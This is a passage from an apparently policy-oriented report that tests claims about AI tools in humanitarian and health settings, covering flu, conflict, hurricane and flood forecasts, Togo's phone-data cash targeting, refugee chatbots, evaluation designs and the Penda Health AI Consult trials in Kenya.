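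The system failed partly because Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 official data points and kept the best matches, so some terms were bound to match by luck. The system was partly detecting winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google also kept changing its search engine, which probably changed what people searched for, so a model that passed its test one year may need testing again the next.

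### Conflict forecasts against no change

Wars are a harder test because most places are peaceful in most months, and a few very deadly wars account for much of the total death toll. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, has run two public forecasting competitions. In the first, researchers predicted how deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models scored worse on common measures than a rule that predicted no change anywhere.

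Despite that result, Vesco argues in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that the complex models were probably picking up a real signal, especially when combined. A rule that always predicts no change also can't warn of an outbreak of fighting. But anyone who claimed at the time that AI could forecast how wars would escalate needed to explain why such a crude rule was so hard to beat.

The second competition asked 13 teams for probabilities instead of single numbers. Probabilities are more useful to an aid agency because a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a steady toll of about one death a month have nearly the same average but call for different preparations. The teams submitted 24 entries by June 2024, using data up to April. The organisers published the forecasts before the test period, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025.

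One reference forecast, Conflictology, treats the death toll from each of the past 12 months as equally likely to recur. If a country had 40 deaths in three of those months and none in the other nine, the forecast for every coming month is a 25 per cent chance of 40 deaths and a 75 per cent chance of none. In February 2025 PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the competition for both countries and smaller areas.

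Those were interim standings. The organisers had added this reference after the competition opened, on the scoring committee's advice, and one team had independently thought of the same approach. A developer's first choice of reference may not be the strongest simple one, so it is worth asking an outside forecaster to suggest another.

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, combined many decision trees to estimate the chance of any deaths in each map square, about 55 kilometres across, and then the likely number. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, they report that their models ranked first among all entries for these squares in the 2024–25 test. The ranking compares contestants with each other, so it doesn't by itself show that the models beat Conflictology.

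They also tested the models on each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October. The table below shows their main model's errors as skill scores. The error measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is lower when a forecast puts more probability close to the true number of deaths. The last column scores the model against whichever simple reference did best that year, a demanding test because nobody could have known in advance which one it would be.

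| Year | Skill against the last known figure | Skill against predicting zero everywhere | Skill against the best simple reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 66% | 10% | 10% |
| 2019 | 30% | 12% | 5% |
| 2020 | 28% | 11% | 4% |
| 2021 | 5% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 23% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 98% | 4% | 4% |

The model beat every simple reference on this measure in all six years, which is an improvement on the first competition. But a developer could truthfully describe its 2023 result as 98 per cent better than repeating the last known figures, or as 4 per cent better than predicting zero deaths everywhere. The last known figures were from October 2022, near the end of an extremely deadly war in northern Ethiopia, so projecting them through 2023 produced a very inaccurate forecast. Predicting zero deaths was far more accurate, although it is useless as a warning.

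The small percentages may understate the model's value. In an average month, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the squares had any deaths, so almost any forecast gets most squares nearly right. In 2021 and 2022, a few squares with catastrophic death tolls dominated the average error, and no method predicted them well. Simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that small differences in these scores can reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality. Their models also clearly beat the references when the comparison covered only countries and years with violence.

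Onsets remain difficult to predict. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model's estimated chance of any deaths was below 1 per cent, but a significant number of people died. The models are better at predicting where people will die than when. That may be enough to help an agency decide where to store food for the year, but not which week to move its staff.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network called HydraNet and an earlier VIEWS model on three kinds of violence. Both did much better than a no-change rule on most measures, but the rule remained competitive on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened.

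General-purpose chatbots have done worse. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two LLMs to predict whether conflict would escalate in 660 cases from 22 countries, without giving them any examples. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from the countries that English-language media cover least, so it did no better there than a rule that always predicts escalation. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the most heavily covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred there. A logistic regression did better than both, using 11 recent measurements and no information about which country they came from. These are old models and newer ones may do much better, which a developer can easily check by running the same regression for comparison.

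Even a good conflict forecast is hard to value if nobody knows which decisions it affects. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but that users rarely tell the team how because of political sensitivities. Without knowing what users do with the forecasts, the team can't set p or calculate a net benefit.

### Hurricanes and record heat

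AI has beaten established methods in weather forecasting. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' positions slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. The official forecasts are hard to beat because experienced forecasters see all the available models before they decide. That season, they did better than the other models, including the usually reliable averages of several models. The comparison left out the season's first two storms because Google's model was not yet available.

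Hurricane strength has long been harder to predict than a storm's path. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), a report by a Florida television station, says that Google's model also gave the best strength forecasts for most periods in 2025, ahead of the NHC. The model kept its lead in predicting paths the following year, and up to 6 September 2026 it had been more accurate than the NHC and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). These figures came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, not from Google.

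The official forecasts no longer provide a comparison without AI. The National Weather Service (2026) reports that the NHC tested AI models with its partners before using them for any decision, then began including them in forecasters' guidance during the 2025 season. Some of the NHC's recent accuracy may therefore come from the AI models its forecasts are compared with. Ministries would do well to follow the same sequence, because the NHC tested the AI on real storms before relying on it, while the existing service continued.

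*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It measured potential accuracy, which is roughly how well each model could do after statistical correction. Google DeepMind's GraphCast did better than the physics-based model on record-breaking events for every weather variable and forecast range tested. This is evidence against critics' earlier suspicion that AI models would fail on such events because their training data contains none. However, short-range forecast skill was generally lowest in the tropics, where many poor countries lie, so a ministry there should ask for results from its own region instead of a global average.

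A study of record heat shows how much a simple correction can help. Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get a range of possible temperatures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) counted how often a record-breaking temperature was above that range.

| Forecast | Records above the whole range |
|---|---|
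| ECMWF's physics-based model, uncorrected | 39–45% |
| Two AI models | 9–21% |
| The physics-based model with a statistical correction | 9–16% |

The AI models missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics-based model, and they did better on scores that account for the whole range of forecasts. But the statistical correction, known as EMOS, did just as well on this count. A weather service that already receives the physics-based forecasts could get much of the benefit by correcting them, while one that can't maintain such a correction may find the AI easier to use.

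This count isn't enough to judge a forecast, because it includes only days when a record was broken. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would miss none of them. The same is true of conflict onsets and floods, so anyone who reports how many rare events a model correctly predicted should also report its false alarms.

### Floods on rivers without gauges

The case for Google's flood model is strongest on rivers that nobody measures. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) used flow records from up to 5,680 river gauges to compare the model with GloFAS, a European system that forecasts floods worldwide. The researchers imitated rivers without gauges by testing the model in places whose records it had not learned from. On one standard measure of accuracy in predicting river flow, it did about as well there as GloFAS did in places where its developers had adjusted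 it to local records. Google's model did better on a related measure, although GloFAS was better at reproducing how much the flow varied.

This is a strong result for 2023, though both systems may have changed since. It is most relevant on rivers without gauges, where villages can't use a gauge rule. On a river with a good gauge upstream, a developer would still have to show that the model beats a warning issued at a fixed water height, because a comparison with GloFAS doesn't establish that.

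A buyer should also check how the researchers defined a correct flood forecast. They set thresholds by how rarely the river reaches them, such as a flow expected once in five years, with one threshold for the predicted flows and another for the real flows. A forecast was correct if the predicted flow passed its threshold within two days of the real flow passing its own. A model that always predicts too little water can therefore still score well, as long as its predictions are unusually high on the right days. This test is reasonable for deciding whether to issue a warning, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts the depth of water in a village.

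Under the two-day margin, a forecast that puts the flood a day too late counts as correct, but families who trusted it could still be at home when the water arrived. If they need 24 hours to move their animals, the test should count only warnings that would have reached them at least 24 hours before the flood.

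## Checking whether crisis tools change what happens to people

An accurate flood forecast doesn't help a family that never hears about it or has nowhere to take its animals. Six things have to go right before a forecast reduces anyone's losses. The hypothetical example below follows 1,000 households in the path of a flood.

| Step | How an accurate tool can still fail | Share who get through | Households left |
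|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model predicts the river correctly but not the broken embankment that floods the village | 90% | 900 |
| Message | The alert goes to smartphones, and most families have none | 40% | 360 |
| Trust | A false alarm last year makes people doubt this one | 70% | 252 |
| Means to act | The village has no boat and no dry ground for cattle | 50% | 126 |
| Action | The person who decides about the cattle is away for work | 80% | 101 |
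| Result | The family saves its goats but loses the rice crop it lives on | 60% | 60 |

The forecast reduces losses for only 60 households. Perfect detection would raise that number to 67. Getting the message to 80 per cent of households instead of 40 per cent would raise it to 121, and a loudspeaker might be enough to do that.

Aid organisations often count the warnings they deliver but not what happens to people afterwards. The Indian Red Cross's *Improving Flood early warning alert system* reports that volunteers delivered more than 90 of Google's flood alerts in the Indian state of Bihar and more than 40 in Assam, all of them accurate according to residents and volunteers. The charity Practical Action reports an outcome for a community warning system in Nepal, where "not a single life was lost" in the latest monsoon. But perhaps nobody would have died that year even without the system.

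### Flood alerts and village volunteers in Bihar

Google began sending flood warnings to Android phones in India in 2018. Bihar is the country's most flood-prone state, but only about one in five respondents to a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages there used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Google and a local charity, Yuganter, therefore recruited volunteers in 2021 to pass the warnings on through loudspeakers, phone calls, text messages and home visits. The volunteers receive training and some payment.

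Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a randomised trial of this arrangement in 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages. Volunteers were assigned to 160 panchayats and not to the other 159. Smartphones in both groups received Google's alerts, so the trial tests the effect of the volunteers, not the forecast.

IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results for two flood seasons. IDinsight interviewed 5,582 households after the 2023 floods, about 79 per cent of the sample.

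| Households with volunteers, compared with those without | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts received per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentage increases in the number of alerts imply that households without volunteers received fewer than one a season, while those with volunteers received three or four. The other rows are harder to interpret without the underlying shares, because a 71 per cent increase could mean that 86 households in 100 heard a warning instead of 50, or 34 instead of 20.

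The volunteers also seem to have changed what people did. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8 per cent more likely to protect themselves before a flood than those without. The summary gives no figure for families on the riverbank, who may gain less from a warning because they can watch the river from home. The J-PAL result is better evidence than an earlier finding by Google and Yale University, reported in Fortune (2020), that receiving an alert doubled the chance of taking protective action. People who receive phone alerts tend to be better off, and may be more able to act with or without a warning.

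Evidence on losses is more limited. IDinsight reports that households with volunteers spent 6,890 rupees (35.5 per cent) less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees (8.9 per cent) less on injuries. Both percentages imply a base of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of total medical spending. If so, the combined fall would be 44 per cent, which is surprisingly large for a warning. Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers also scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being. They were less likely to draw on savings, mortgage possessions, cut essential consumption or take out new loans.

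These results are promising, but they don't yet show whether families lost fewer animals, crops or houses, or whether fewer people died. Jagnani and Pande list lost assets and lives as open questions in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*. The registration also lists several broad groups of primary outcomes instead of one main measure, so readers of the final paper should check which results the researchers emphasise. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe flood season, but the volunteers also need training and pay in mild seasons.

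Warnings can't prevent some losses. Jagnani and Pande describe Jogender Yadav, a farmer who received no warning before a flood in 2022. He took his cattle to higher ground on a government barge while his wife guarded their house from the roof, and the flood destroyed their entire crop. An early warning might have made moving the cattle safer, but the couple could not have moved the crop.

The trial also can't show how much the AI forecast contributes, because volunteers could pass on a simpler warning. On the Ratu River, which flows from Nepal into Bihar, a sensor under a bridge alerts a volunteer's phone when the water passes a fixed level. He tells volunteers downstream, including one across the border, then checks the sensor in case debris has caused a false reading, according to Dialogue Earth. Google's model may well give more notice than a sensor like this. A third group of panchayats,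 with volunteers who relayed warnings from such a sensor, would show what the model adds.

### Choosing who gets emergency cash in Togo

AI can also help decide who receives aid. In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, a programme that paid people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, so it used the occupations in its voter list to find informal workers around the capital. Later that year it worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly on a different method to reach the rural poor.

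Wealth estimates from satellite images were used to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. A second model then estimated how poor each phone user in those cantons was. To train it, the researchers had surveyed 8,915 phone users and matched their answers to records of their calls, texts, mobile payments and movements between phone masts. The model ranked the other users by how closely their phone records fitted the patterns linked to poverty. The programme could afford to pay the poorest 29 per cent.

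*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with several others. The table shows each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent it would miss if all the methods paid the same number of people.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
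| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers only, the best occupation rule | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Household register with ten questions | – | 40% |
| Household register with a fuller formula | – | 37% |

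In the rural programme, the model missed fewer poor people than any other method the government could have used. It still missed more than half of them, and a rule that paid only farm workers came within six percentage points of the model. In the national simulation, the farm-worker rule did slightly better than the model. The government already had the data to apply this rule but had not considered it.

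According to the paper's summary, the model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with geographic methods. These are relative reductions. The 21 per cent is a fall from 67 to 53 per cent, compared with targeting the poorest cantons in the rural programme, and the 4 per cent is a fall from 52 to 50 per cent in the national simulation.

A full household register would have done clearly better, but Togo could not have built one during a pandemic. The 37 per cent is also a best case, because the researchers developed and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate with age. The model also loses accuracy as its data get older, and when they were about 18 months old, the loss was nearly as large as the model's gain over the geographic methods.

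The rural figures are also uncertain because the phone survey could not measure what people consumed. The researchers instead estimated poverty from 12 household characteristics, which explain about half of the differences in consumption nationwide. They trained the model to predict this estimate and tested it against the same estimate, so the exclusion error shows how often the model disagreed with a rough measure of poverty.

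### Who never reached the model

All the figures in the table leave out people without phones, who could not receive the payments under any method. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women owned a phone in 2018–19. Some non-owners could still take part by registering with their own SIM card on a borrowed phone. But the programme was most likely to miss the people it was meant for, because households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 in those that gave one.

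Many phone users also dropped out before the model ranked them. Of 100 poor phone users with voter cards, about 35 tried to register. Registering took four attempts on average. If the overall success rate of 72 per cent applied to this group, 25 succeeded. The model identified 61 per cent of the poor people who had registered, so about 15 received money. This total is approximate because the rates come from different sources. A perfect model would have raised the number to 25. If all 100 had tried to register and the other rates had stayed the same, 44 would have received money, though the programme would have needed a larger budget.

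Radio advertisements and help with registration might therefore have reached more poor people than a better model. People without phones would have needed another route, such as in-person registration and cash payments, which the government avoided to limit infection.

### Smaller payments to everyone

Togo could also have paid everyone who registered. Dividing the rural budget of about $4 million among all 154,238 people would have given them about $26 each, compared with about $89 each if only 29 per cent were paid. Equal payments need no phone records and can't exclude a registered person by mistake, but most of the money would go to people outside the poorest 29 per cent.

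Aiken and colleagues simulated this choice with a formula for how much money is worth to people at different levels of consumption. Under the formula, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. In the simulations, every selection method did better than equal payments, provided the programme chose the number of recipients and the payment size well.

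This result depends on a moral judgement as well as data. Someone who gave less priority to the very poorest would see less benefit in selecting recipients. A government might also prefer equal payments because they are quick and easy to explain, or because neighbours would resent a selection nobody understood. Equal payments by phone would still have missed everyone who could not register.

### What follow-up studies found

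The payments themselves were small, and they had small benefits. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* describes a randomised trial with 49,083 people whom the model had selected. Of these, 27,673 received monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50 for five months, and the rest received the same total later. By May 2021, the first group scored 0.064 standard deviations higher on food security and 0.072 higher on mental health.

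The trial tested the effect of the cash, not the selection method, because the model had selected everyone in both groups. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* blurs this distinction by crediting the machine-learning approach with improving food security and mental health. To test the selection method, researchers would have to use the model to select recipients in some areas and a simpler rule in others.

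Phone records missed the improvement in food security that the surveys found. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) suggest that short-term changes are hard to detect in a rural population where most people are similarly poor. An agency can't assume that data good enough to choose recipients will also show whether the aid worked.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, added costs to the comparison. Their main data come from the cash programme in Bangladesh described earlier, where a household survey found many more of the poorest than phone records did. The survey cost about $1.25 per household, while checking one more phone user costs almost nothing. With a $5 million budget and 100,000 households to check, the survey would leave $229 for each recipient and the phone method $236. The extra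 $7 did not make up for the phone method's lower accuracy.

The result in Togo was different, because surveys there cost about $4 per household and the phone method's accuracy was closer to the survey's. Using the same kind of formula as in the earlier simulation, the researchers calculated that the phone method would achieve 68 per cent of the benefit of perfect selection, the survey 66 per cent and simply choosing the poorest cantons 62 per cent. This comparison again left out households that the researchers could not match to a phone.

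Surveys are worth their cost when a programme has a large budget for each household it checks. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a survey would be better in 66 of 95 countries and phone records in 10. In the other 19, the answer depends on whether costs and accuracy are closer to those in Bangladesh or in Togo. In a sudden emergency, speed may also justify using phone records.

People may care how an agency chooses recipients as well as whom it chooses. In Bangladesh, households were 35 percentage points more likely to call selection by a community meeting fair than selection by phone records. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had told the households almost nothing about how the phone method worked. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, argue that an unexplained algorithm may be acceptable in a crisis but not in a permanent programme. They also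 warn that people may change how they use their phones in order to qualify. Togo's government planned to stop using its system after the pandemic.

### Chatbots for displaced people

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, runs Signpost, an information service for refugees and other people in crisis. Signpost publishes web pages on topics such as asylum and health care, and its staff answer questions on social media. In 2018, 11,000 users sent them 94,200 messages, according to Mercy Corps' *Signpost Digital Initiative Reaches 1 Million People Across Three Continents*.

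The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the IRC was testing AI chatbots in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy. The IRC hoped they would help it reach half of the world's more than 117 million displaced people within three years. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a description the organisation submitted to data.org, says that its AI agents will support people at scale "while removing language and geographic barriers". These claims are about reach, and it is unclear whether anyone has compared the chatbots with Signpost's own moderators or web pages, so a funder should treat any advantage over them as unproven.

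An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that 1,000 people a day need to know how to renew their asylum papers.

| Service | People who get an answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed hotline | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Maintained web page | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Chatbot | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

The chatbot gives the most correct answers and by far the most wrong ones. Compared with the web page, it gives 360 more correct answers and 140 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is likely for a question about a clinic's opening hours, but not for one about an asylum deadline, where a mistake could make someone lose the right to stay. The IRC could let a chatbot answer the first kind of question and pass the second kind to staff.

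Signpost already has staff, web pages and chatbots, so the IRC could randomly send people who ask routine questions to a moderator, a web page or the chatbot. Two weeks later, interviewers who didn't know which service each person had used could ask people what they had understood and whether they had reached the clinic or office they needed. The test needs real users because, as in the British trial of medical chatbots described earlier, they may leave out important details or misunderstand a correct answer. The IRC should also count people who gave up waiting for a moderator, since speed may be the chatbot's main advantage.

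### Building a comparison in an emergency

An emergency rarely rules out every kind of trial. Aid agencies often lack the money or staff to help everyone at once, so some people have to wait whether or not anyone studies them. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) reports a trial in which households that received digital payments initially skipped meals on about 0.5 fewer days than the comparison group, which averaged 2.6 days. Where an ordinary trial is impossible, evaluators have four main alternatives.

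**Researchers can randomise before the crisis.** The researchers in Bihar assigned volunteers to panchayats before the floods came. GiveDirectly planned a similar trial for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families, according to The Xylom. Some families would receive $85 before a flood, some would receive it afterwards, some would receive only a warning, and some would receive nothing. If families with early cash did much better than those with only a warning, the main obstacle would be money, not information. However, the crisis may not come, or may strike only a few of the chosen areas. If a quarter of Bihar's 319 panchayats flooded in one season, only about 80 would provide evidence on flood losses.

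An agency that can't help everyone at once can draw lots to decide who gets help first and use those still waiting as the comparison group, as in Togo. *Fast Action for Floods*, by Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, similarly compares cash paid within days of a flood in Bangladesh and Nepal with the same amount paid months later. This design can't measure long-term effects, because the comparison ends once everyone has received help.

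Evaluators can **vary the message** by sending everyone a warning but choosing at random which version each person gets. In 2020 Google redesigned its flood alerts to include pictures, nine local languages and the expected water level in each village. It could have sent the new version to a randomly chosen half of the affected areas first and compared how many people moved their animals. Such a test shows which warning works better, but not whether either is better than no warning.

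**Compare areas just above and below a trigger.** Suppose an agency sends cash to every village where the forecast flood level is at least 10 metres. Afterwards, 30 per cent of households in the paid villages have lost livestock, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. The cash seems to have done harm, but only because the paid villages had deeper water. The evaluator therefore looks at villages close to the trigger:

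| Forecast level | Cash | Households that lost livestock |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 to just under 10 metres | No | 21% |
| 10 to 10.2 metres | Yes | 15% |

These villages faced nearly the same flood, so the cash probably reduced the share of households losing livestock by about 6 percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if officials can adjust a forecast so that a favoured village qualifies for the cash, or if another agency uses the same trigger to send boats. It also measures the effect only near 10 metres, and the cash might do more or less good in a deeper flood.

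The agency has to record the forecasts, the trigger and the list of villages that received payments as events happen, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them months later.

### Ethical limits

No evaluation should withhold a warning that already exists, costs almost nothing to send and may save lives. The evaluation in Bihar randomized only the extra help from volunteers, and the comparison villages kept the phone alerts they would have had anyway. GiveDirectly's plan includes a group that receives nothing. Withholding cash from that group is easier to defend than withholding a warning, because the charity can't give cash to everyone. If the charity has a reliable forecast of a dangerous flood, it should warn that group too, even if doing so makes the trial less informative.

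A lottery is fair when there isn't enough help for everyone and the people in it have similar needs. A family already trapped by water should get help first, outside the trial. The limits on harm described earlier apply here too, and a clear rise in injuries in one group should stop the trial.

Aid can be less useful when it arrives late. People in Togo's comparison group eventually received the full amount, but a payment in June could not replace meals they had missed in February. Nobody told them beforehand that the money was coming. This kept them from borrowing against it, which would have distorted the results, but also from planning. Researchers should have to justify that kind of secrecy to an ethics board.

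People who depend on an agency for food can't easily give free consent. Interviewers need to make clear that refusing to answer won't affect anyone's aid, and the agency has to keep that promise. With phone records, a model can also score people who never agreed to take part. In Togo, the researchers asked everyone in the phone survey for consent before matching their answers to their phone records, but the model then estimated the wealth of millions of other subscribers. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, but outsiders can often still identify some of the people in such data. In Bangladesh, the researchers never handled the raw records. The phone companies' staff extracted the statistics the model needed, and only for households that had consented.

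Björkegren and Blumenstock found that few of the rural Togolese they spoke to minded the government or companies seeing their data, but many wondered whether their neighbours would see it.

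## A health claim checked in full: the AI Consult trials in Kenya

AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In July 2025, its developer and OpenAI announced that it had reduced errors at clinics in Nairobi. A year later, a randomised trial reported whether patients had recovered better. Few AI health tools have had both a public claim like this and a later trial of patient outcomes, so this case allows a close comparison between the two.

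The developer is Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are open day and night and together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and treats everything from coughs to high blood pressure.

### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8 per cent), including 37 with a major safety concern. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases should have found about eight, so Penda's reviewers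 probably applied a more lenient standard. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 cases, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. The AI reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Clinicians changed nothing in 62 per cent of cases.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. When a clinician moves from one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, to the next, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's name, along with instructions that describe Penda's clinics and summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines. A reply arrives in about three seconds. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't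 have to follow it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool gave a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert. She also says about half of the tool's recommendations are helpful, but that does not show how often cases like this one occur.

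### The July 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. (The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page swaps two digits in one group's size, which seems to explain the larger total.)

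OpenAI chose 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to look for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. They didn't know the study was about an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, from 1 March, and its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
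|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18%) |

OpenAI said in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that using the tool throughout Penda would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. It added that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor". Park (2025) covered the study for TIME magazine the same day in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, writing that AI could reduce errors "by as much as 16%" and quoting Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, as saying that the findings had changed the standard of care Penda expects.

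The yearly totals are probably too high. Korom and colleagues applied the study's results to all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits, but only about 62 per cent of visits at the Nairobi clinics were of the kind they studied. The rest included visits to buy medicine or have a laboratory test, for which clinicians usually write no notes. If the tool makes no difference to those visits, the totals fall to about 14,000 and 18,000.

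### What the error figures measured

The physicians judged the clinicians' notes, which didn't always match what the clinicians had done. A clinician who listened to a child's chest but didn't record it could receive a poor score for the examination. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. This is most likely for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest, and less likely for a change from one drug to another.

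The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score for treatment (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.22. With errors in roughly half of visits, this means that two physicians agreed on whether there was an error about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had guessed. Random disagreement tends to hide real differences, so it doesn't account for the result. But it does mean that what counts as an error is much less definite than the claim of 29,000 averted errors implies.

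A more serious problem is that the group with AI also received coaching. In February, clinicians with the tool often ignored its red alerts. From March, Penda had colleagues coach them and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. In the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, the share stayed near 40 per cent.

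Before the coaching, the reductions were 6 per cent for diagnostic errors and 4 per cent for treatment errors, and both could have been due to chance. Penda had also spent February fixing slow replies and unhelpful alerts, so better software may explain part of the later improvement. The 16 and 13 per cent reductions are for AI combined with coaching, compared with neither. Visits were also longer, typically 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

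Korom and colleagues reported patient outcomes. Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit, and 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60 per cent of patients did not respond. OpenAI included this result in its announcement and said a randomised trial was under way.

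### What happened to patients in the randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use Penda's records system with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription, or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events counted as treatment failures. The patients, callers and physicians did not know which clinical officers had used the AI.

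This trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation funded it and the health charity PATH sponsored it, whereas OpenAI paid for the first study and helped analyse it. But Korom and another author of both papers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
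| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment begun after that diagnosis | 17.4% | 23.5% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

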